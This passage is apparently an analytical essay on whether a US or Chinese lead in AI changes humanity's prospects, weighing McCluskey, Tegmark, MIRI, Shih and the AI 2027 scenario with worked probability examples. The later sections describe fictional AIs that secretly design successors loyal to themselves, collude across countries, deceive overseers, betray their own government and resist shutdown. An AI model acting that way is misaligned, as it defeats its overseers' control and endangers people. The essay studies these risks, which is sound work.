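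Such a company would be harder to run from China, where, McCluskey notes, the rules mostly prevent foreigners from acquiring voting power. McCluskey's impression is that Chinese court cases depend heavily on *guanxi*, or personal connections, whereas American courts have mostly resisted the corruption in the other two branches of government. When a commenter called the claim about American courts controversial, McCluskey replied that it rested on subjective impressions from many reports. The host country would matter even more in Bostrom's own version, in which its government could block dangerous products or halt development altogether. McCluskey's stated reason for preferring American-dominated investors is to be one of them, which is unlikely to persuade many people outside the United States.

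### Who belongs to the nation

If a benign AI rules, a lot depends on whom it cares about. McCluskey thinks Westerners tend to apply their morals to everyone, so an American project might be more likely to build an AI that cares about all sentient creatures. But he also sees Western culture as individualistic, which might make the project less willing to compromise with outsiders.

One commenter saw a clearer difference in who can become a citizen. The United States naturalises nearly a million people a year from all over the world, while it is almost impossible for anyone outside the Chinese diaspora to become a Chinese citizen. The commenter concluded that if a superintelligence served the nation that built it, people who are neither American nor Chinese would do better with an American one.

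Some evidence supports the claim about China. Tsang (2025) reports Xi Jinping's view that anyone with Chinese blood is Chinese and should strive to be a Chinese patriot, and notes that it is unclear whether Uyghur or Tibetan blood counts. *Flowing without Roots*, a study of foreigners' descendants in mainland China, suggests that Chinese citizenship doesn't guarantee being seen as Chinese. It describes an Arab-Chinese woman who holds Chinese citizenship and has lived in China all her life, but belongs to a group that others refuse to see as Chinese.

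But a million new citizens a year is only about one in 8,000 of the world's people, so hardly anyone would benefit by becoming American. The argument works only if a country that admits foreigners is also more likely to care about those who stay in their own countries. That is plausible, though the commenter conceded that immigration bans have recently been popular in the United States.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

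McCluskey expects a lone ruler with a loyal superintelligence to feel too secure to need to suppress dissent and to gain little from policies that hurt people. With superhuman advice on how to help, even a slightly altruistic ruler could do a lot of good. McCluskey therefore expects most rulers who are not psychopaths to use near-absolute power mostly to help people. OscarD partly shares this optimism about secure rulers but reaches the opposite conclusion about how much it matters which country leads.

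The economic record of past autocrats is not encouraging. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were only as common as expected by chance, while those with unusually bad growth were more common than chance would predict. Most of the successful ones took power after the growth had begun. Rizio and Skali give the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years and amassed about $5 billion while his people became much poorer.

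None of these rulers had a superintelligence, which weakens the comparison. Good advice from one could prevent the harm that autocrats do through incompetence, and a ruler with robot factories could steal far more than Mobutu did and still leave everyone rich. Cruel or dogmatic rulers could still do harm.

Such people may be especially likely to end up in charge. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. A participant in its forum discussion adds that we should expect anyone who takes over to have much worse values than average. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 leaders. The 14 with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, scored lower on agreeableness and emotional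 stability and higher on narcissism and other dark traits. Scholars who dislike a leader's politics may also judge his character harshly, so the real difference could be smaller. And because all the leaders had stood in elections, the study can't show whether the CCP is better or worse at keeping such people out.

McCluskey gives Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan as examples of fairly non-psychopathic leaders. Wei Dai, who had said he might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, was nonetheless surprised to see Deng on the list and asked whether McCluskey knew that Deng had approved the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters. McCluskey knew, and considered it one of several evil things Deng did, but replied that wanting to keep one's party in power is too common among politicians to be much evidence of psychopathy. He also thought Deng had allowed more freedom than self-interest could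 readily explain, whereas Xi seemed more Maoist.

Dai thought the two men's different incentives explained most of this. He posted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro that generally matched his understanding. After the Cultural Revolution, the party needed economic growth to survive, so Deng had good reason to free the economy. In 1978 he tolerated the Democracy Wall, where people put up posters criticising the government, as long as most of the criticism hurt his rivals. Once he had sidelined them and people began to criticise him on the wall, he closed it and imprisoned the movement's leaders.

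That episode is some evidence against McCluskey's prediction, because Deng became more repressive after he became more secure. It doesn't refute the prediction, since Deng was still far less secure than a ruler with a superintelligence would be. Mao may be a better test. Another commenter pointed out that late in his rule, when his power was unassailable, Mao encouraged radical students and workers to attack the party bureaucracy, probably out of political idealism. The commenter meant to show that a Communist leader can act against his own interests. But the result was the Cultural Revolution, so the example also shows that a secure ruler with sincere ideals can do enormous harm.

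### What nationality predicts

McCluskey has little confidence in the current leaders of China, the United States or OpenAI, or in the frontrunners for the American presidency in 2028. He concludes that variation within each country is "dramatically larger than the difference between countries". This is the post's central claim, but even if true, it wouldn't mean that the difference between countries is small.

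Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good ruler produces a future worth 0.9 and a bad one a future worth 0.1. An American winner has a 60% chance of being good and a Chinese winner a 40% chance. The averages are then

United States: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

China: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

If the two countries are equally likely to win, the winner's nationality accounts for only 4% of the variance in how the future turns out. When one possible ruler from each country is compared, the American is better 36% of the time, the Chinese ruler is better 16% of the time, and otherwise they are equally good. But expected value depends on the averages, which differ by 0.16.

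The gap can also be written as

(0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16

The first bracket is how much better a good ruler is than a bad one, and the second is how much more often the United States gets a good one. Wide variation between rulers makes the first bracket bigger, which makes any difference in the second matter more. For the country not to matter, the second bracket has to be close to zero. McCluskey rightly asks which institutions are best at keeping psychopaths out of power, but a handful of impressions of famous politicians are not enough to settle it.

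The example does support McCluskey's advice to worry less about who wins and more about which scenario we end up in. Replacing a bad ruler with a good one is worth 0.80, five times as much as changing the winner's nationality, though it may also be much harder to do.

Nobody has measured how well different people would rule the world, but economists have tried to measure how much leaders affect growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) use a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for leaders and about 1 point for countries, after removing differences between regions. On these figures leaders vary more than countries, though hardly "dramatically". Good leaders are also very hard to tell from bad ones. Of about 650 leaders with at least three years in office, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the effects of only about 45 from zero. If economists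 can rarely identify good leaders from decades of growth figures, McCluskey's and Dai's judgements of Deng and Xi deserve little confidence.

The figure for leaders resembles an earlier estimate in *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005), which looked at 57 cases in which a leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause. Jones and Olken found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, and that the effect was strongest for autocrats with the fewest constraints.

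So a leader's personality matters most where institutions are weak. McCluskey's argument about variation applies to the United States only once someone there has escaped the control of courts, Congress and voters. The first scenario assumes that this happens, but an estimate of the value of an American lead would have to include the chance that it doesn't.

### If the winner conquers everyone else

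Near the end of the post, McCluskey considers the possibility that one country uses its lead to seize control of most of the world. McCluskey doesn't predict whether this would happen, so this part of the post gives no figure for d, but it does argue that even conquest by the "wrong" country might do less harm than people fear. McCluskey describes communism as a utopian ideology, most of whose adherents genuinely want a pleasant society, and says the CCP is somewhat embarrassed when it has to use force against dissidents, unlike "the Putins and Trumps". In McCluskey's account, the CCP's worst disaster, the famine under Mao, happened because officials who wanted to please Mao convinced him that China had achieved agricultural miracles. McCluskey argues that a superintelligence would have less need to lie, and expects the CCP to be very different once AI has cured 99% of its delusions.

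The famine is a weaker example than it looks, because Mao did hear that the Great Leap Forward was going badly. His defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him in 1959, and Mao purged him and continued with it. The owner of a loyal superintelligence may likewise not want to hear the truth from it. McCluskey considers the danger that either the CCP or half of American voters will develop "LLM psychosis" (delusions developed through talking with chatbots). He predicts that the risk is low, but admits he has no argument strong enough to persuade sceptics. Dai did not think the risk was low if it includes AI corrupting or manipulating people's values.

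Good intentions are not very reassuring either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those of Mao's regime. Fanatics are certain that they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. A fanatic could sincerely want a pleasant society. Today's CCP is far less fanatical than Mao's, which helps McCluskey's case, but it is probably also less utopian.

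Dai doubted that the ideals drove Communists. He suggested that nearly all humans subconsciously pursue power and status, and use utopian ideologies as a tool for doing so. As evidence, he cited the CCP's many internal purges, which were often based on confessions extracted by torture. McCluskey replied that an ideology affects the people who use it more than a tool would. He said the best evidence was the mostly peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union, whose leaders used surprisingly little force to save themselves.

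Dai agreed this was fair but noted that other Communist governments had used more force. He thought his theory in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* could explain the exception. In that theory, the conscious mind is like a slave whose unconscious master wants power, but the slave is in charge from day to day and may act on its ideals before the master can stop it. Another commenter gave a simpler explanation, that Mikhail Gorbachev was unusually committed to change for a Soviet leader. If so, the Soviet collapse is better evidence that individual leaders matter than that Communism makes leaders gentle.

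Dai's theory applies to nearly all humans, so it gives no reason to trust an American conqueror more than a Chinese one. McCluskey says very little about what American domination would be like, so even a fairly pleasant picture of Chinese rule can't show that the difference is small.

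## Writers who put loss of control before nationality

McCluskey leaves out the risk of losing control, but other writers base their whole view of the race on it. Some expect AI to escape human control whoever develops it. Which country leads would then matter little. If m is 0.95 in both, the gap of 0.6 between their values of V in the first invented example shrinks to 0.03. Others think one country would be more careful, an argument that could favour either. A writer can't easily hold both views, because if m is close to 1 in both countries, it can't differ much between them.

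### A race both countries would lose

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, argues against a strategy that Amodei and RAND call the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, deny chips to its adversaries, use the AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that backed the coalition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

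Tegmark thinks an American race to build AGI would become a suicide race, in which both countries lose massively as soon as either finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and he expects China to respond with its own race, leading both countries to cut corners. He argues that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He therefore thinks an American victory would probably end with AI overthrowing the US government and every other human authority.

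One commenter thought the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of doom from AI at 5–25% and guessed that he would give permanent authoritarianism 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Another pointed out that such figures can hide agreement, because

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

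Tegmark and Amodei might agree about the first factor on the right and disagree only about the second. Tegmark replied that the comparison doesn't justify building AGI in any case. He argued that even if authoritarianism is far more likely than extinction, both countries could build only AI they can control, and nuclear deterrence would still stop either from conquering the other.

Tegmark calls AI that people can control "tool AI". Under his proposal, governments would make companies prove with numbers that their systems are safe, as regulators already do for medicines and jet engines. AGI would fail the test until somebody learned to control it. Tegmark doesn't think this has to begin with a treaty. Neither the US government nor the CCP wants a company to build something that would overthrow it, so each has a selfish reason to stop its own developers. Once both had done so, they could put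 pressure on everyone else.

Commenters found several gaps in this argument. A government might accept some risk of losing control if it thought the alternative was its rival taking over. It could also regulate consumer products strictly while its military worked on AGI in secret. And some people would want to build AGI in a sealed laboratory to find out how dangerous it is, so more alarming warnings might lead them to spend more.

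The most important objection was that racing can be rational even if an AI takeover is very likely, provided that China will race whatever the United States does. Suppose, as in the first invented example, that a future under American control is worth four times as much as one under Chinese control, and that the United States would win if it raced. Then it should race unless dropping out would make the Chinese project more than four times as likely to keep control of its AI. That could happen, since a country with no close rival has less need to hurry, but such a large effect is a lot to expect. Elsewhere in the discussion, Tegmark wrote that he had yet to hear a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense if the race is suicidal. He is right if control is practically impossible for everyone, but his evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody knew how to control AGI in 2024.

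In a later post, Tegmark describes the AI safety community as increasingly split into two camps. One camp holds that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own group should therefore build it first.

### An American project or a halt

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of about 400 research questions organised around four possible futures. The team rates how dangerous each one would be:

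| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development together, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to gain control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

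The American project, which the team bases on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, must do seven things: stay ahead, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian power grab. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 21%. However, they aren't independent, and hitting a technical limit would be disappointing rather than catastrophic. The team considers the project "unacceptably dangerous".

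Unlike Tegmark, the team gives a reason to fear an American victory even if the AI obeys. Its high rating for bad lock-in covers outcomes such as a stable global dictatorship, which someone in either Washington or Beijing could set up. A V of 0.8 for the United States would then be too high.

These ratings are judgements with no probabilities attached. They describe how safe each future would be once it had come about, which makes the halt look better because it is probably the hardest to bring about. The team admits that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy, and that learning to proceed safely could take decades. The table also has no row for a Chinese national project, so a reader could accept every rating and still think it matters enormously which country wins if there is no halt.

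A halt might also favour one country. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) points out in a footnote that the United States is mostly building AI while China is mostly working on its chips. A treaty that stopped both from building AI but let China go on improving its chips would leave China in a better position than before. Alexander thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chip development, compensate the United States or wait five to ten years until China had caught up. One of Tegmark's commenters raised the separate problem that, as training gets cheaper, governments would have to police smaller and smaller computers, perhaps including home computers within ten years.

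### Would the CCP restrain AI to protect itself?

If keeping control is possible but difficult, it matters which country would try harder. The June 2026 essay makes a case that China would. Its author had once accepted that American companies must win, but was persuaded otherwise by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego.

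In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih said the CCP is very afraid that someone inside or outside the party will use AI to usurp its power. Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology on the party's seven-member Standing Committee, had said at Davos that China couldn't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expected the party to place people throughout government agencies and companies to stop AI systems if necessary. He was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team for this.

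The essay concludes from this that the more obsessed with power you think the CCP is, the more you can trust it to prevent a rogue superintelligence, because one would be the greatest possible threat to the party's power.

The interview supports only part of that. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih gave the example of AI producing content about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could control it. People watching for forbidden content could easily miss a misaligned model that avoided politics while looking for a way to escape, especially in a laboratory before release. Shih also said that winning the competition with the United States is very important to Xi Jinping personally, and expected the government to help DeepSeek as much as possible, including with finding chips.

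Earlier in the interview, Shih had used the party's instinct to preserve its power to explain why China makes bad policy. He said the party will accept deaths or a few years of slower growth if the alternative is losing some of its control, for example because scientists become more independent. This is a serious problem for the essay's argument, because someone has to tell the leadership that its most important AI project is unsafe, and independent scientists are the people most likely to do it. A party that won't tolerate them may be very capable of stopping a dangerous project but not know when it should.

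The United States has the opposite weakness. American scientists can say what they like, but the government has much less control over the companies. According to the essay, Americans have repeatedly told pollsters that they distrust AI, yet as of June Congress had passed none of the bills that might have made it much safer. Politicians might not feel able to act until a dangerous model had escaped.

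### Chips, court rulings and investment

The essay's author also argues that China is already putting other goals ahead of speed. The United States now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing was refusing them to protect its own chip industry.

Later reports describe a partial refusal. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that some chips had arrived, but that companies, each allowed up to 100,000, had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that Nvidia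 sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them there.

The details of Beijing's limits on H200 purchases don't suggest fear of losing control. A government with that fear would restrict the training of new models first, because training is how AI becomes more capable. Officials instead reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. AsiaOne attributes the limits to reluctance to depend on American technology.

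Alexander gives much the same explanation. He thinks China wants to avoid depending on any foreign power and expects to need about ten years to catch up on chips. Until then, in his view, it plans to stay a year or two behind American models and win by putting AI to use faster in factories, drones and robots. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise worry much more about a gap of a year or two. The essay also considers this possibility. If it is right, China is going slowly because it expects less from AI, and it could speed up as soon as it expected more.

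The court rulings against dismissing workers because of AI are also weak evidence. They reduce what AI companies can earn, because an employer who must keep paying the worker saves little by buying the AI. But mass unemployment could cause unrest, which is reason enough for the party to publicise such rulings. The author concedes that the rulings may mean less than they appear to from abroad. The rulings also slow the use of AI in workplaces, but the newest and least understood models are in the developers' own laboratories.

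Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. The essay's author thinks a government desperate to win would want more private investment. Even with $56 billion added for Chinese government funding, the highest estimate the author found, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment.

But private investment is low partly because of how the Chinese economy works. Shih explains that the state controls the banks and has them lend to industries it considers strategic, whether or not the borrowers make money, and that local governments fund startups with borrowed money. Alexander notes that DeepSeek has little access to venture capital. Chip shortages also contribute, since a company that can't get enough advanced chips has less to spend money on.

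All this evidence describes a China that is behind, but to estimate the effect of a Chinese lead, we need the m of a China that is ahead. China would struggle to get ahead while turning away chips and spending so much less. If it did take the lead, Beijing would probably have decided that AI mattered more than it now thinks, and that decision might end any caution that comes from its present priorities.

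### Why a Chinese lead might be more dangerous

The essay raises the concern that officials hide bad news, and mentions Chernobyl. An official posted to an AI company might ignore a problem or order a superficial fix to avoid being known as a troublemaker while the country is trying to win a race. An employee who went public would probably be punished, so a warning would work only if it went privately to superiors who wanted to hear it.

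Shih's account of how China's leadership makes decisions adds to this worry. He told Patel that nobody in the small groups where Xi settles policy would dare to disagree with him, and that Xi purges senior officials who stall. China's caution might therefore depend on what one man believes about AI. Xi could stop a project he thought was dangerous much faster than Congress could, but if he thought it was safe, officials who might otherwise stop it would have strong reason not to.

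*Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a forum discussion, gives other reasons to think a Chinese win would be worse for existential risk ("x risk"). One participant doubted that China would tolerate its own Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone, if the party's line was to pursue AI aggressively. OscarD likewise expects a Chinese project to have fewer people who understand the danger. Chinese labs publish few safety tests, which is consistent with that.

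How much this matters depends on how much effort can achieve. A participant cited Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety, as thinking that a developer could have a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover, maybe 50%, by spending about 5% more than is commercially convenient. If that little extra spending helps so much, a small difference in diligence between the countries could change m a lot. If nothing a developer could afford would help, as Tegmark fears, the same difference would barely change m.

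Censorship might also raise the risk if training a model to give false accounts of politically sensitive events makes it better at lying, a skill a misaligned model could use. The June essay's author looked for evidence of this and found little. In one recent comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while the only two American models tested scored about 47% and 59%. In a game with hidden roles, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o both deceived better than any Chinese model. These tests are weak evidence about the best models of either country today. The author also mentions an audit in which DeepSeek's model often included sensitive material in its private reasoning but left it out of the answer. The author sees this as ordinary censorship, like an American model refusing to explain how to make drugs. But the audit does show that censorship can train a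 model to keep its private reasoning separate from what it tells people, which makes the model harder to supervise.

OscarD argued that a Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, leaving no time for caution. Participants in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* said a large American lead would have benefits besides time for safety work. American companies would be more willing to pause, and China might be more likely to accept a ban proposed by the country in the lead, because the warnings would sound less like a trick. Americans who worry about AI also have more influence over American companies than over Chinese ones.

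All of these benefits depend on the United States slowing down. The person who started the discussion thought governments would eventually have to shut down or take over profitable and popular AI projects, and was not confident that the United States would do it.

One participant guessed that two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory comes from a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths from a worse future if humans keep control. The participant added that the split depends on whether the extra risk from a close race counts as part of the harm of China winning. In the first invented example, the difference in m accounts for at most a seventh of the gap, so anyone who accepts the participant's split must expect a much larger difference in m, or a smaller one in V, than the example assumes. Another participant had heard the same people give takeover as their main reason for worrying about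 China in one conversation and Chinese values in another. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument from m when it comes from someone who already wanted America to win.

### Why more powerful AI could raise the stakes

Some people who fear losing control of AI still care who leads. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that the more you expect AI to change the world, the more you should want free countries to reach it before China does. He says people who worry about AI safety do want to beat China, because anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it.

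The emphasis differs from his earlier post, in which he thought choosing between Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg wasn't worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival. The two positions are compatible if survival comes first and the choice of leader second. But his rule holds only if the chance of keeping control doesn't fall too far as AI becomes more powerful. If more powerful AI widened the gap in V from 0.1 to 0.6 but cut the chance of keeping control from 0.9 to 0.1, it would matter slightly less who led.

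Alexander mostly avoids choosing, because he thinks safety costs very little. The main American safety bills of 2025 asked large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that such rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, so even with that 2% cost it could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best. He reckons a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If the length of the lead depends on the logarithm of computing power, the 2% cost shortens it by only three to six days.

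Selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which large exports would cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. He finds it odd that some of the people who most fear safety rules, such as David Sacks, also favour those sales. Safety rules might help the United States stay ahead, because secure data centres keep out Chinese spies as well as containing dangerous AI, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

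That is a convincing answer to anyone who opposes modest rules for fear of China. It doesn't help much with the measures that Tegmark and the MIRI team think necessary, since disclosure and testing don't stop a company from building AI it can't control. Alexander says most people who want a pause want one that includes China. If China refused, the United States would have to decide whether to pause alone, a choice he avoids. Epoch AI and CAISI have since put the American lead at seven or eight months, which is less than he assumed, so a one-year pause would use up all of it.

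## AI 2027 and other scenarios of a takeover in the late 2020s

Scott Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, the best-known story of how the race could end, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, up to a decision in autumn 2027 about whether OpenBrain should slow down. The story then splits into two endings, both with superintelligence. Alexander rewrote the group's forecasts to make them readable, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group.

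The AI Futures Project says its goal in AI 2027 was to predict accurately, not to recommend. But value judgements are harder to avoid in a story than in a table of forecasts. Somebody has to be in the lead, somebody has to end up in control, and the ending has to sound happy or sad. Readers may finish it believing that it matters which country wins, without having seen an argument for that. One way to check whether the choice of country matters in the story is to swap the two countries, keep everything else the same and see whether the ending changes.

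### Why the United States leads

The United States leads in both endings because it has more chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Even if China put most of its chips into one project while American companies kept theirs separate, the Chinese project would have 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading American one 15–20%. It adds that China would be in a strong position if AI took off only in the 2030s, when it might be making many more of its own chips. The American lead is therefore a forecast that depends on when AI takes off, and it doesn't show that the group prefers America.

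The scenario put China about six months behind the United States in mid-2026, close to the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. This supports the authors' forecasting, but it is not evidence about how good either country's future would be.

By September 2027, AI is doing nearly all of OpenBrain's research, and the staff find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause could give China the lead "and with it, control over the future", so d, the chance that a lead becomes lasting control, is close to 1 in this story.

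### The race ending

If the committee keeps Agent-4, the AI secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China is soon three months behind and desperate for a pause. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to topple his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the US president agrees.

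In 2028 DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. Each AI warns its government about the other country's weapons, and both governments put AI in charge of more of their armed forces. The AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to help both countries flourish, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons, then colonises space.

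Swapping the two countries in the scenario would change almost nothing. The leading country would still refuse to pause because it was ahead, the two AIs would collude, and everyone would die. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says that the Chinese AI's goals might have differed somewhat from Agent-4's, but that the project left out the details because they "didn't seem important". The formula relies on a similar assumption, since A, the value of a future that AI takes over, is the same for both countries.

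If the two countries swapped roles, the story might change in one respect, since a leading China might accept the pause that the United States refuses. But in the other ending, where the two countries are briefly level, the CCP "succumbs to wishful thinking" and picks an alignment method that won't slow DeepCent down. AI 2027 depicts the same government as cautious when it is clearly losing and reckless when it still has a chance, so in this scenario a country's caution depends more on its position in the race than on which country it is.

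AI 2027 also makes it clear that this ending is terrible, but assigning a number to A still requires a moral standard. By 2035 laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth and do "enormously successful and impressive research", while the AI keeps scans of the victims' brains for study or revival. Someone who values discovery for its own sake might score this slightly above zero.

### The slowdown ending

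In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the United States loses its lead. The president restores the lead by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. OpenBrain uses this computing power to build a series of better-aligned models, ending with the superintelligent Safer-4.

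DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. It also has fewer alignment experts. If the countries changed places, China would have the spare computing power to be careful, and the United States would be unable to slow down without falling further behind. China might still have fewer alignment experts, as OscarD would expect, in which case its risk of losing control (m) would be higher than America's was when America led.

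In July 2028 the Chinese AI, now called DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all. The two AIs divide up space, with most of it going to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 and none to China's government. The treaty that government signs is a decoy, and DeepCent-2, which supposedly represents it, regards the Chinese population as "an annoying impediment". In 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is under "obvious US control".

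DeepCent-2 had offered to let Safer-4 replace the CCP with an American puppet state in return for an extra few percent of the resources in space. That would be an awful bargain on OscarD's scale, where most of the value lies far from Earth, because the CCP was going to get nothing in space anyway. It might still be a good bargain for the more than a billion people living in China.

The AI Futures Project calls the coup "magnificently orchestrated" and the age after it "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". A reader in Beijing could truthfully say that a foreign superintelligence conspired with a disloyal Chinese one to overthrow the Chinese government and put the world under foreign rule. Elections would be a real gain for people who have never had them, but a smaller one if Washington decided what the elected government could do.

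### Who controls the American superintelligence

The committee that controls Safer-4 consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, so Americans in general don't control it either. In its summary, the AI Futures Project calls this an "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" but adds that most of what the committee does with this power turns out well for everyone else. Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, are more critical, describing the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

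In an appendix, the AI Futures Project says that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, probably for good, and that both outcomes are plausible. It expects the long run to be very positive for most people compared with expectations in 2025. That is a much lower standard than the best realistic future, so V could still be small.

Which country leads matters most to whether the committee can keep power. AI 2027 describes how the committee might lose it: a member tells the press or Congress about a plot, Congress demands control of the AIs, and opponents of a power grab try to delay it until the next election. All of this depends on a free press, a legislature that can defy the executive, and elections the rulers might lose, none of which China has. If Victor Shih is right about how little Xi Jinping's colleagues dare to disagree with him, a split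 within the leadership is also less likely there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee that gives up power leads to a future worth 0.8 and one that keeps it leads to a future worth 0.2, in either country. If the American committee has a 50% chance of giving it up and a Chinese one 10%, then

V (United States) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

V (China) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The gap of 0.24 would disappear if the American committee were as unlikely to give up power as the Chinese one. An American advantage in this ending therefore depends on institutions that the committee could destroy.

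### What the authors say about China

Kokotajlo told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he doesn't want China to get superintelligence before the United States, and that if the United States slowed down alone and China took the lead, that would also produce "a terrible future". But he expects an all-out race to end in loss of control. He also fears that even if the AI is aligned, the people in charge of it will set up a dictatorship or oligarchy unless they agree to share power.

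In the same interview, he put the chance of doom from AI at about 70%, while Alexander put it at about 20%. If we treat these figures as m and apply them to both countries, they show how far two people can agree on a story and differ on what is at stake. With the values of V from the first invented example, 0.8 for the United States and 0.2 for China, and a lead that always settles matters, the effect of leadership is

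Kokotajlo: (1 − 0.7) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

Alexander: (1 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48

Neither gave separate figures for the United States and China. Alexander pointed out that his 80% chance of survival includes many bad outcomes, such as oligarchy, so an American V of 0.8 is probably higher than he would give.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project says it is most concerned about misalignment and would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing. But it also says that small differences in how well the United States enforces chip sanctions could determine whether the outcome is "total American domination of the future" or total Chinese domination. It thinks a US government that understood this would put enforcement above even national defence. That advice is for readers who mainly care about the arms race, but it implies a very high d.

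*AI 2027* does not endorse everything its fictional Americans do. In the slowdown ending, the president rejects a compromise with China in favour of Marc Andreessen's "We win, they lose". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people at AI companies plan to build superintelligence first and then beat China. He said the scenario depicts what this might look like, and that the world is "unfortunately" moving towards it. Kokotajlo's group has since recommended that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

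### When the AI fights back

A later scenario, written with the AI Futures Project's help, changes two assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the real industry, and it has Agent-4 resist shutdown.

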